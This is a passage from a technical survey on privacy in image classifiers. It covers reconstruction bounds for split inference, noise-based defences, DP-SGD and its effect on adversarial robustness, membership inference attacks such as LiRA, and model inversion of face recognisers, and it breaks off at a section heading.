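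The harmless perturbations of Chen and colleagues are an extreme case because they do not change the activations at all. Conversely, a perfectly robust network could send a feature vector that contains a copy of the whole picture. To show that noise fails to hide a picture, one must also examine the directions in which the network reacts weakly, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did.

A bound close to zero does not prove that an attack works. The search may have missed a better δ, and an attacker may be unable to compute the precise estimate that the bound permits. Chaudhuri and colleagues ran no reconstruction attacks, so their ImageNet result shows that a privacy guarantee is missing but does not demonstrate a leak.

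### Attackers who know what pictures look like

When the bound is far from zero, it can overstate an attacker's minimum error. Real attackers know what pictures usually look like, so their estimates are biased towards typical pictures. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, give the example of an attacker who ignores the message and always answers with the average picture. If a pixel value varies with a standard deviation of 0.25, this attacker's typical error is 0.25, well below the minimum of 0.76 given by the bound in the table above. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, make the same objection to both bounds and derive one that avoids this problem, but it applies to training data.

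*Reconstructing Network Inputs with Additive Perturbation Signatures* (Moran and Juvekar, 2019) shows that an attacker with prior knowledge of similar inputs can recover much of an encrypted one. The attacker can add chosen perturbations to a user's encrypted digit and see only whether the network's answer changes, not what the answer is. For each of 100 random directions, the attacker measures how far the digit has to move before the answer changes. A second network, trained on other digits, turns these 100 distances into pictures that show the right digit and often its slant and stroke width.

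The attack works because handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could. No unbiased method could recover 784 independent pixel values from 100 numbers. The attack also shows that an attacker can identify an input from its distances to the network's mistakes, which researchers usually measure to judge robustness.

Maeng and colleagues therefore use the van Trees inequality, which covers biased attackers as well. For an average picture, the mean squared error per pixel value is at least

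1 / (F + P).

Here F measures what the noisy message reveals, and P what the attacker knows in advance. For Gaussian noise, F is the average over typical pictures of

(sum of the squared entries of J) / (d · σ²),

where d is the number of pixel values. This is the average Fisher information per pixel value. If pixel values vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 0.25, P is 1/0.25² = 16. For F = 10, the typical error is then at least √(1/26), or 0.196. The Cramér-Rao bound would give √(1/10) = 0.316, which is more than the 0.25 that anyone can achieve by guessing the average.

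The new bound held in an experiment with artificial data whose distribution was known exactly. For real pictures, P has to be estimated, and the estimate can miss some of what an attacker knows. On CIFAR-10 pictures with almost no smoothing, an attack achieved a smaller error than the calculated minimum. Maeng and colleagues therefore recommend treating the bound as a guideline when P is uncertain.

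### Sending fewer activations

Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest combining noise with shorter feature vectors. Without prior knowledge, a server cannot recover 24,843 independent pixel values from a vector of a few hundred numbers, even if no noise is added.

For the ImageNet networks, sending fewer numbers would not reduce accuracy. The 25,088 activations of ResNet-18 are 512 measurements at 49 positions each, and the network averages over the positions before the final classifier. The device could do this averaging and send only the 512 averages. Averaging divides the standard deviation of the noise by seven, so the device could add noise with a standard deviation of σ/7 to the averages without changing the server's accuracy. The server could have computed these noisy averages from the longer message, so it cannot learn more from the shorter one.

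But the 100 distances that revealed a digit show that even a short vector can reveal a picture to an attacker who knows what kind to expect. Shortening the vector removes detail, but it may not remove the detail the user cares about.

### Noise that adapts to the picture

Noise does less damage if it falls mainly on parts of the picture that the task does not need. Kariyappa, Dia and Qureshi (2021), in *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection*, put a small network on the device that gives each pixel value x a weight w between 0 and 1. The device then sends

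w · x + (1 − w) · v,

where v is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Training adjusts this network and the server's classifier together to minimise

loss − λ · (sum of ln(1 − w) over all pixel values).

The second term penalises weights close to 1, so the network keeps a pixel clear only if doing so helps the classifier enough. A larger λ means more noise. When the task was to detect smiles, the network kept mainly the area around the mouth clear, and only in the green channel.

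In a test on MNIST, the server had to decide whether a digit was below 5, while an attacker tried to identify the digit. With adaptive noise, when the server was 98 per cent accurate, the attacker succeeded 48 per cent of the time. With an earlier method that used the same noise pattern for every picture, the attacker succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only whether the digit is below 5 would guess it correctly 20 per cent of the time, so the adaptive noise still revealed a good deal about the digit.

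In *Noisy Adversarial Representation Learning for Effective and Efficient Image Obfuscation*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2023) add Gaussian noise to the activations instead. They train the encoder with that noise and against a simulated attacker. On CIFAR-10, the server's task was to classify images as living things or objects, and the attacker's was to identify the exact class.

| Method | Accuracy on the main task | Attacker's accuracy |
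|---|---|---|
| Noise on the picture | 87.8% | 54.4% |
| Activations after the last block, no noise | 98.0% | 56.0% |
| Activations after the last block, with noise | 94.3% | 19.8% |

An attacker who knows only whether the picture shows a living thing or an object can guess the class 20 per cent of the time. The attacker in this test therefore learned practically nothing beyond the answer to the main task. This protection is much better than we would expect from the argument about fragile networks, because training changed the encoder. An encoder trained under noise can spread the two main groups far apart and shrink the differences within each group until the noise hides them.

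Neither method comes with a proof that it hides the input. Kariyappa and colleagues estimated how much information the noisy picture shares with the original, but the only other evidence comes from attackers that the two teams trained themselves. A better attacker might find more. In the comparison by Jeong and colleagues, an earlier defence called DeepObfuscator left the attacker with 73.8 per cent, even though its developers had also trained it against simulated attackers. The user also has to trust the encoder, which the server's operator would normally supply. Kariyappa and colleagues expect users or the open-source community to test it on public data.

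### Training for low Fisher information

Maeng and colleagues train the encoder to keep F low, so that their bound limits what any attacker can do. They add noise during training, insert a layer that compresses the activations, and reward the network for making its activations large relative to the noise that a given F requires. They tested a ResNet-18 that was 92.7 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 without protection, and split it at three depths.

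| Where the device stops | 1/F = 10, noise only | 1/F = 10, with training | 1/F = 100, noise only | 1/F = 100, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 10.7% | 74.4% | 10.1% | 58.0% |
| After block 4 | 22.1% | 91.4% | 12.9% | 84.3% |
| After block 6 | 78.5% | 92.4% | 33.5% | 87.6% |

Noise alone nearly destroyed the network's accuracy at the first two splits, as premise (c) predicts. With training, accuracy at the split after block 4 fell by little more than one percentage point at 1/F = 10. This result did not carry over fully to text. A language model that judges whether film reviews are positive was 91.0 per cent accurate without protection. At the latest split and 1/F = 10, its accuracy was 90.3 per cent with noise alone but only 83.0 per cent with training.

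F is an average over all pixel values, so it can be small even when a few directions leak a lot. For a CIFAR-10 picture, 1/F = 10 means the total information is 3,072 × 0.1 = 307. If all of it concerned the average brightness of ten equal areas, the server could estimate each average to within about 3 levels out of 255, giving it a very coarse but accurate version of the picture. Maeng and colleagues also point out that preventing reconstruction does not necessarily stop an attacker from inferring a single property, such as a person's sex.

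*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) converts the same quantity into an estimate of how certain the strongest possible attacker can be about the input.

### Stronger attacks and tighter bounds since 2025

Reconstruction usually becomes harder when the device runs more layers, according to earlier experiments described in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. Part of this protection may come from the weakness of the attacks. According to Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, earlier attacks worked mainly on shallow networks and made too little use of knowledge about real images. Their attack searches inside an image generator, adjusting its layers one group at a time. This keeps the reconstruction realistic while bringing its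 activations closer to those the server received.

On the defender's side, Hwang and colleagues replaced the average in the earlier bound with a calculation that treats each direction separately. The encoder with two inputs shows the difference. Its Fisher information is 1,000,000 for the first input and 0.01 for the second. With P = 16 for both, the bound of Maeng and colleagues gives a mean squared error of at least

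2 / (1,000,000.01 + 32) ≈ 0.000002,

which suggests that the encoder hides nothing. The new bound is

½ · (1/1,000,016 + 1/16.01) ≈ 0.031.

That is half of what an attacker would get by guessing both inputs, and correctly reflects that one of them is hidden.

The new bound can also apply to encoders without noise, provided that for every picture, changes in some directions don't affect the encoder's output. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, no attack had an error below the bounds. The bounds were close to the attacks' errors for simple linear encoders but loose for deep trained ones. Hwang and colleagues don't know whether depth adds protection that their bound misses or whether their attacks were too weak.

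The bound for noise-free encoders depends on which directions we judge the encoder to ignore. Hwang and colleagues counted a direction as ignored if the encoder's response to it was below 0.0001 times its strongest response. When they raised this threshold to 0.01, attacks did better than the bound allows. Counting only directions with exactly zero response always gave a valid bound, but a very loose one. An attacker can still read a weak signal if no noise covers it, so the practical version of the bound, which uses a nonzero threshold, rests partly on experiments.

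They also found a limit that no encoder can avoid. On MNIST, attackers produced recognisable digits from messages that had barely improved the bound over pure guessing. Averaging all training pictures of the digit 1 gives an image that closely resembles most handwritten 1s. A server that learns only the label, about 3.3 bits of information, can therefore draw a good likeness of the picture. The label reveals much less on CIFAR-10, where the average of all cat pictures doesn't resemble any particular cat.

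## Noise during training and its effect on robustness

Noise added to a single picture, or to its feature vector, has to hide that picture on its own. Noise added during training only has to hide each picture's contribution to a change in the weights, which combines contributions from thousands of pictures.

### How DP-SGD protects a training record

Abadi and colleagues proposed DP-SGD in 2016. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, set out its steps:

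1. Draw a random batch of training pictures. In the standard analysis, every picture joins the batch independently with the same small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights separately for each picture.
3. Clip the gradients: shorten any that is longer than a limit C to length C, keeping its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
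5. Divide by the batch size and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Adding or removing one picture changes the sum by at most C, so each step is a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C. If each step uses every picture, its average privacy loss is C²/(2σ²C²) = 1/(2σ²). These losses add up, so T steps have the same total loss as a single step with a noise multiplier of σ/√T, and four times as many steps require twice the noise for the same guarantee.

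Choosing batches at random greatly reduces the privacy loss from each step, because any given picture is usually absent. If each picture enters the batch with probability q, a step that guarantees ε_DP to the pictures in the batch guarantees ln(1 + q(e^(ε_DP) − 1)) to the whole dataset. For ε_DP = 1 and q = 0.01, this is 0.017. Summing it over 1,000 steps gives 17, but the proven total is much smaller with better accounting methods, which use the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Two methods can give different values of ε_DP for the same training run, so Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state which one they used, in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*.

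The privacy guarantee limits how much the weights depend on any one training record, but not how the finished network reacts to a perturbed new picture. An untrained network with random weights is perfectly private because it has used no data, yet Daniely and Mehalel proved that such networks can have adversarial examples close to a picture.

Adversarial examples do not weaken the privacy guarantee of DP-SGD, which adds noise to training gradients. The sensitivity of a feature vector depends on the network that computes it, but DP-SGD clips gradients, which limits their sensitivity to the clipping bound C, however fragile the network is.

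### What the noise costs

The noise has one entry for every weight. With 10 million weights and a noise multiplier of 1, its length is about C × √10,000,000, or 3,162C, where C is the maximum length of each clipped gradient. The clipped gradients of 4,096 pictures add up to a length of at most 4,096C, which they reach only if they all point the same way. If they were at right angles to each other, their sum would have a length of at most 64C.

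Training can still work because the noise is spread across millions of directions, and its standard deviation along the average gradient is only C. Larger batches help because the sum of the gradients grows with the batch while the noise stays the same, although each picture then takes part in more steps.

| Private training data | Public pictures used beforehand | ε_DP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
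| CIFAR-10 | None | 1 | 56–57% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 1 | 94.7% |
| ImageNet | None | 8 | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | A different dataset | 8 | 86.7% |

The second row comes from Mokhtari and colleagues and the last from Google DeepMind (2022). *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) gives the third figure for DP-SGD and lists 39.2 per cent as the best result from any method in that setting.

Training on public pictures first helps greatly, but the privacy guarantee then covers only the pictures used afterwards. The benefit depends on how similar the two sets are. Mokhtari and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained network on medical images at ε_DP = 1. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 78.5 per cent for chest X-rays and about 70 per cent for photographs of the retina. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer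 Networks*, trained a network on upright CIFAR-10 pictures without privacy, then fine-tuned it privately on rotated ones. Its accuracy fell from 91 per cent without rotation to 43 per cent at 45 degrees.

Protecting the pictures but not their labels is a weaker guarantee that may allow higher accuracy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε_DP = 1 for a method of this kind, without public pictures. Before computing the loss, the method replaces the network's output probabilities with random ones drawn from a distribution around them. Backpropagation then uses the network's internal activations, which still come from the original picture, so the guarantee extends to the weights only if the proof accounts for this second use of the picture. Privacy proofs are easy to get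 wrong, so Mokhtari and colleagues invite outsiders to verify the results on their leaderboard.

### Evidence that private networks are more fragile

Tursynbek and colleagues trained the same small digit classifier with and without DP-SGD (σ = 1.3 and C = 1, which gives an ε_DP below 5). The private network was less robust on all five of their measures.

| Measure | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
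| Accuracy on clean digits | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy under PGD, L∞ budget 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy under PGD, L∞ budget 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Average L2 distance to the nearest boundary | 1.97 | 1.65 |
| Average accuracy on corrupted digits | 90.7% | 74.7% |

The gap between the networks grew to as much as 15.4 percentage points under a single gradient-sign step. The private network's loss also curved about 100 times as sharply as the ordinary network's, each measured in its most curved direction. Among the corruptions, a change in brightness caused the widest gap, with accuracies of 96.7 per cent for the ordinary network and 27.6 per cent for the private one.

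On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the decision boundary was 11 per cent shorter after private training. Tursynbek and colleagues did not compare accuracy under attack on this dataset because the private network was 11 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures.

They also found an apparent exception. Raising C raises the noise, whose standard deviation is σC. When C was large, the private network's accuracy levelled off under strong single-step attacks, so very noisy training seemed to improve robustness.

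Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, traced this exception to gradient masking. They trained two small digit classifiers with many combinations of σ and C. For one classifier, PGD's success rate also levelled off when C was 10 and σ was 2 or 3. But an attack that uses only the predicted labels fooled these networks on 98 and 94 per cent of digits with an L2 budget of 1, compared with 19 per cent for ordinary training. In the private networks, more gradients were exactly zero and others were up to about 20 times as large as usual, which leaves PGD with little useful gradient information.

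The next table shows how large a change the Carlini and Wagner attack needed to fool each network on every digit, and how often the label-only attack succeeded at an L2 budget of 1.

| Training | First network, L2 change needed | Second network, L2 change needed | First network, fooled by labels alone | Second network, fooled by labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 1.20 | 27.5% | 19.1% |
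| Clipping without noise, C = 1 | 1.11 | 1.41 | 38.0% | 19.5% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.06 | 1.37 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 57.2% | 86.9% |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 91.5% | 93.6% |

Boenisch and colleagues conclude that private training makes networks less robust. Their evidence is strong for C = 10 but mixed for C = 1, where fooling the second network took a slightly larger change than after ordinary training.

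Privacy depends on σ and not on C, so the third and fourth rows of the table have the same guarantee. If nearly all gradients are longer than the limit, raising C from 1 to 10 makes both the clipped gradients and the noise ten times as large. Unless the learning rate, which scales each step, is lowered as well, the network takes much larger, noisier steps and gains no privacy. Privacy therefore doesn't require most of the fragility in the table.

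### Equally private networks can differ greatly in robustness

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, attribute the earlier results to such settings. They took a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures and trained only its final classifier on CIFAR-10, with ε_DP = 2. At a learning rate of 1/64, the classifier was 89.5 per cent accurate on clean pictures and 81.0 per cent accurate under a PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 2/255. At a learning rate of 1/2, with the same privacy guarantee, clean accuracy rose to 92.7 per cent, but accuracy under attack fell to 27.0 per cent.

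At larger budgets, the contrast was even greater.

| Training of the final classifier | Clean | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, settings chosen for accuracy | 92.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Private, settings chosen for robustness | 89.7% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary, settings chosen for robustness | 94.3% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| Private, with adversarial training | 90.5% | 75.6% | 53.6% |
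| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 93.4% | 83.1% | 67.0% |

Private training can thus beat ordinary training if neither uses adversarial examples, but with adversarial training the ordinary classifier was again ahead. Weakening the privacy guarantee by raising ε_DP from 2 to 8 increased accuracy at 4/255 only from 68.9 to 71.1 per cent.

The earlier example with one strong measurement and one faint but reliable one suggests why a low learning rate helps. Training that starts from zero first weights the measurements in proportion to their averages, 1 and 0.1. It reaches the most accurate weights, 1 and 40, only after longer training. A classifier that stops early is less accurate, but flipping its answer typically takes a change eight times as large.

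Bu and Zhang also prove that a private linear classifier can be the most robust one possible against attacks of a certain size. They fix the weights and train only the threshold between two classes, one of which varies more than the other. Tight clipping gives every example equal influence on the threshold, which results in a threshold well suited to a classifier under attack. The analysis leaves out the noise, so the benefit it describes comes from clipping, which gives no privacy by itself. The results for Boenisch and colleagues' second network at C = 1 fit this account. Clipping alone increased the size of the change needed by the Carlini and Wagner attack from 1.20 to 1.41, and adding noise lowered it again.

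There are two reasons for caution about the CIFAR-10 results. All the attacks Bu and Zhang ran follow gradients, so gradient masking could have made the networks seem more robust than they were, although this is less likely when private training changes only the last layer. The advantage also largely disappeared when Bu and Zhang trained whole networks to recognise smiles in photographs of faces. At a budget of 2/255, one type of network was 1.2 per cent accurate under attack after ordinary training and between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent after private training. They had not tuned these networks for robustness, but the result shows that private training does not automatically make a network robust.

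### A theory for two-layer networks

Xu and Chen studied mathematically how privacy noise affects what a network learns. Their network has one hidden layer, and every artificial picture consists of two patches. One contains a pattern that identifies the class and the other contains random noise. They define the feature-to-noise ratio as

F = (length of the class pattern) / (standard deviation of the privacy noise).

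The upper bound on the loss for clean pictures includes a term proportional to 1/F that longer training does not remove. This term is larger for rare patterns, so private training may perform worst on unusual pictures.

An attack with budget ε, measured in the Lp norm, can raise the bound by a constant times

(T·C/m + √(Td)·σₙ/m + √d·σ₀) · ε · d^(1−1/p).

Here T is the number of training steps, d the number of values in a patch, and m the number of hidden units per class. The standard deviations of the privacy noise and the starting weights are σₙ and σ₀. The middle term arises because the noise moves the weights at random. After T steps, this movement has a length proportional to √(Td)·σₙ, and an attacker can align the perturbation with it. For a fixed privacy guarantee, σₙ must grow in proportion to √T, so the middle term grows in proportion to T.

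The upper bound on the loss can rise without the loss itself rising. The proof also assumes that the class patterns are much larger than the privacy noise, that each batch contains a fixed share of the dataset, that the learning rate is small and that the network's confidence never reaches 100%. The model has none of the faint patterns that make ordinary networks fragile, so it cannot show whether privacy noise would stop a network from learning them.

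In experiments at ε_DP = 3, Xu and Chen lowered the ratio by shrinking digits inside a larger blank border. As the border grew, accuracy fell from 97 to 86 per cent on clean digits and from 95 to 1 per cent under PGD at 4/255. These results agree with the theory, but a smaller digit also gives an ordinary network fewer pixels to rely on, so privacy noise may not be the only cause.

### Privacy and certificates in one network

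A network can have both a privacy guarantee for its training data and a robustness certificate for its predictions. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) combines DP-SGD with randomized smoothing, which needs a network that can classify noisy pictures. For each training picture, the method creates several noisy copies, averages the gradients of the copies and the original, and clips only this average. One picture therefore changes the sum by at most C, regardless of the number of copies. Clipping each gradient separately and adding them up would multiply the sensitivity by the number of gradients.

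Smoothing the trained network does not weaken the privacy guarantee either, because it does not use the training data again. The table gives certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.25 and smoothing noise of σ = 0.25. The private networks have ε_DP = 3.

| Training | Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% |
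| DP-SGD with noisy copies | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |

The first two rows again show no consistent effect of privacy on robustness. The last row shows how much noisy copies help, but not how much privacy lowers the certified share, because the ordinary network was trained without noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues certified 61 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures at this radius without privacy, about 19 points more than Wu and colleagues did with it. This gap is only a rough guide to the effect of privacy, since the network of Wu and colleagues had a different design and had first been trained on ImageNet.

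Wu and colleagues also tried adversarial copies, which raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 44.3 per cent but took much more computation. They recommend random noise and found that a few copies work about as well as many.

In the digit classifiers trained with plain DP-SGD, most test digits had small input gradients, but a separate group had very large ones. Clipping may explain this, because it shortens the large parameter gradients that unusual digits produce during training and so prevents the network from learning those digits properly. Adding noisy copies moved the input gradients towards smaller values.

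### What an attacker can reconstruct after DP-SGD

A large ε_DP gives little indication of how well an attacker could reconstruct a training image. Bourne and Allison instead calculate a lower bound on the reconstruction error. They assume an attacker who knows every other training record and the distribution the images come from, and who sees the weights after every step.

Unlike the Cramér-Rao and Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds, theirs does not require the attacker's estimates to be unbiased, because it counts bits of information. Let γ be the number of bits that training reveals about one picture to someone who knows all the others. Whatever method the attacker uses, the reconstruction can carry at most γ bits about the picture. Rate-distortion theory, which studies how accurately a message of limited length can describe something, then gives the smallest possible error. For one normally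 distributed number with standard deviation s, the typical error is at least

s · 2^(−γ).

An attacker who learns nothing from training has γ = 0 and an error of at least s, which is the error from guessing the average.

The limit on γ depends only on the sampling probability q and the noise multiplier σ, so it is the same for a fragile network as for a robust one. In each step, the attacker must in effect tell a normal distribution centred on 0 from a mixture centred on 1 with probability q and on 0 otherwise. For q = 0.01 and σ = 1, each step reveals at most about 0.00012 bits, so 10,000 steps reveal at most about 1.2 bits.

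Pictures have thousands of values that do not follow a normal distribution. Bourne and Allison therefore transform each picture, split the result into small blocks, and estimate the uncertainty in each block from sample pictures. The bound must allow for all γ bits concerning the same block. If the values were normally distributed and γ were 10, blocks of 16 values would give a minimum error of 2^(−10/16), or 65 per cent of the error from guessing. If the 10 bits were spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the minimum would be 99.8 per cent. Assuming the full leakage for every block is the main identifiable reason why the bound is lower than the errors of actual attacks.

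At ε_DP = 8, the minimum error in reconstructing an image was 68 to 75 per cent of the error from guessing the average picture, across four image collections. For photographs of faces, it was 51 per cent at ε_DP = 16. The classifier at that setting was 96.1 per cent accurate, one percentage point below a non-private classifier. Taken literally, ε_DP = 16 lets one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of nearly 9 million, so the reconstruction bound is far more informative here. If pixel values vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, the 51 per cent bound implies a typical error of at least 33 levels out of 255. That rules out an exact copy on average, but a face might still be recognisable.

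The bound is an average over all pictures, so an attacker may reconstruct some of them more accurately. It also assumes that the training pictures are independent, which fails if the data contain several photographs of the same person. It does not address membership inference, because the attacker is assumed to know already that the picture was in the training data.

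## Whether robust models reveal more of their training data

Several studies have found that adversarial training makes a network's training data easier to infer. DP-SGD limits what training can reveal about any one picture, whether or not the finished network is robust, but nothing guarantees such a limit without it.

### Membership inference

Networks tend to be more confident about pictures from their training data than about new ones. In the simplest form of membership inference, the attacker guesses that a picture was in the training data if the network gives the picture's true class a probability above a single threshold. If half the pictures tested were in the training data, random guessing is right 50 per cent of the time.

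Song, Shokri and Mittal argued in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) that adversarial training makes this guess easier. Such training lowers the loss everywhere within the perturbation budget around each training picture, but the loss around unseen pictures may stay high. Under a PGD attack, their robust CIFAR-10 network classified 96.1 per cent of its training pictures correctly but only 46.6 per cent of the test pictures.

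That gap is enough for a membership attack. The attacker perturbs a picture and guesses "member" if the network still classifies it correctly. The guess is right for 96.1 per cent of members and 53.4 per cent of non-members, or 74.7 per cent on average. Using a threshold on the network's confidence in the perturbed picture raised the average to 75.7 per cent. Against an ordinary network, Song and colleagues reached only 57.4 per cent. They used unperturbed pictures there because PGD makes an ordinary network misclassify members and non-members alike.

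Leakage also rose with the perturbation limit used in training, from 66.5 per cent at 2/255 to 72.4 per cent at 4/255 and 75.7 per cent at 8/255. To measure how much each network depended on individual pictures, Song and colleagues removed ten training pictures at a time and retrained the network. The robust network's confidence in the removed pictures changed more than the ordinary network's.

Robust training did not always increase leakage. Song and colleagues also tested three training methods that lower a provable upper limit on a network's worst-case loss. On photographs of faces, these methods raised the attack's accuracy from 55.9 per cent to as much as 76.1 per cent. On pictures of clothing, they lowered it from 57.1 per cent to 52.7 per cent or less. The clothing networks trained with these methods had failed to fit even their training data, so they responded to seen and unseen pictures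 in much the same way.

Greater robustness can also come with less leakage. When Song and colleagues penalised differences between a face recogniser's scores on clean and attacked pictures, the recogniser's accuracy on attacked test pictures rose from 77.6 to 88.5 per cent, while the membership attack's accuracy fell from 68.8 to 63.1 per cent. They leave open whether the conflict between privacy and robustness is fundamental.

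They also attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with PixelDP, which uses differential privacy to limit the effect of small changes to a picture's pixels. The attack was right 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 55.9 per cent for an ordinary classifier. A classifier can therefore use noise that provably stabilises its answers and still leak more about its training set, which PixelDP was not designed to protect.

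### Stronger membership attacks

A single threshold doesn't account for some pictures being easier than others. Setting a separate threshold for each picture greatly improves membership inference, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). To do this with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the attacker trains many networks, half with the picture in question and half without it. The attacker converts each network's probability p for the true class into a score, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits one normal distribution to the scores from each half. The attacker then calculates how much more likely the target network's score is under the distribution for networks trained with the picture than under the distribution for those trained without it.

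Suppose an unusual picture scores around 4 in networks trained on it and around 0 in networks that weren't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A score of 3 is then e⁴, or about 55, times as likely if the picture was in the training data. An easy picture might score around 7 with training and 6.8 without, with the same standard deviation, so a score of 7 is only 1.02 times as likely if it was in the training data. An attacker who applies one threshold to every picture would still flag the easy picture first, because its score is higher.

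*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of attack matters when false positives must be rare. On CIFAR-100, a simple confidence threshold was right 75.6 per cent of the time overall. But when the attacker could mislabel only one non-member in 1,000 as a member, the threshold identified 0.08 per cent of members, fewer than random guessing would, while LiRA identified 25.7 per cent.

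They then used LiRA to compare training methods, with the same limit on false accusations.

| Training | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members caught, CIFAR-10 | Members caught, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 8.2% | 34.2% |
| Ordinary, with Gaussian noise on the pictures | 92.6% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| Adversarial training | 82.2% | 23.8% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 80.0% | 17.9% | 60.2% |
| Adversarial training with AWP | 82.6% | 10.6% | 39.9% |

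Under the stronger attack, adversarially trained networks still leak more than ordinarily trained ones, but the amount varies widely. AWP, which perturbs the weights as well as the pictures during training, removed most of the increase. Li and colleagues found that among adversarially trained networks, greater robustness did not necessarily mean more leakage. Training on noisy pictures barely changed the leakage, so random noise alone may not explain the PixelDP result. However, Li and colleagues chose settings that kept test accuracy high, and stronger noise might have a larger effect.

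The gap in accuracy between seen and unseen pictures is more closely related to the success of some attacks than others. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained with different kinds of altered pictures, the gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the success of a threshold attack but only 0.22 with that of LiRA. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of test loss to training loss. The two findings are compatible, because a network can classify seen and unseen pictures about equally well but be much more confident about those it has seen.

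DP-SGD would limit this leakage, but combining it with adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy. In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) tried the combination on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell from 81 to about 39 per cent and robust accuracy from 36.0 to 23.9 per cent. This happened even with a noise multiplier of 0.05, which is too low for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Accuracy does not always fall this far, however. Bu and Zhang kept a clean accuracy of 90.5 per cent at ε_DP = 2 by training only the final classifier of a pretrained network.

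Luo and Li propose a cheaper remedy, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

average loss + λ · (variance of the losses within the batch)

The pictures most at risk tend to be unusual ones with high losses, and the penalty discourages the network from treating them very differently from the rest. The penalty reduced the share of members that LiRA identified from 20.3 to 12.4 per cent, while robust accuracy fell by about one percentage point. But it does not guarantee protection against other attacks.

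### Reconstructing a face

Model inversion aims to reconstruct a person's face, rather than to determine whether one photograph was in the training data. In the main attack used by Torp and colleagues, the attacker has the face recogniser's weights and an image generator trained on photographs of other people. The attack searches the generator's possible faces for one that the recogniser confidently assigns to the target. A separate classifier, the evaluator, then checks whether the result looks like the right person. On a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities, the evaluator matched 88.2 per cent of reconstructions from an undefended network to the right person.

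Many defences assume that this attack works because the network keeps too much information about its training pictures. One of them, BiDO, penalises a statistical measure of the dependence between pictures and activations. Torp and colleagues found that the published version did not lower this measure. When they retuned BiDO so that the measure fell sharply in most of the layers they examined, reconstruction succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the 78.0 per cent for the published version.

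Next, they shuffled the labels, so that the photographs filed under one name showed different people. The network memorised 99.6 per cent of these labels, but the attack no longer worked. The distance between the reconstructions and the nearest training picture under the same name, measured with another face recogniser, rose from 0.77 to 1.25.

This shows that memorisation alone does not make the attack succeed. But the pictures under each name no longer had a common face to reconstruct. Memorisation can still reveal whether a picture was in the training set. The network gives the shuffled label for 99.6 per cent of its training pictures, but would match a random label on a new picture only about once in 530 tries. An attacker who knew the shuffled labels could therefore identify training pictures with about 99.7 per cent accuracy.

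In another experiment, Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8 per cent of the pixels in every training photograph, always at the same positions. The recogniser trained on the remaining pixels had an accuracy of 91.0 per cent, and the attack succeeded for 59.2 per cent of reconstructions. Deleting the pixels gave little protection, since the attack succeeded only slightly more often, for 63.4 per cent of reconstructions, against a network trained on complete photographs but stopped early, at an accuracy of 91.7 per cent.

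Under bounds like those Chaudhuri and colleagues calculated, the deleted pixels would count as perfectly protected, because no unbiased method can estimate a value that never influenced the network. The attack's generator can still fill in the missing parts without contradicting these bounds, because it already contains knowledge of what faces look like.

The experiment also does not show that a network can leak faces it has no information about. The remaining 2.2 per cent is about 1,100 pixels, slightly more than in a whole CIFAR-10 picture, and these were enough for the network to tell hundreds of people apart. The number of pixels a network is given is therefore a poor measure of how much information it has about a face.

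### Robustness as a predictor of reconstruction

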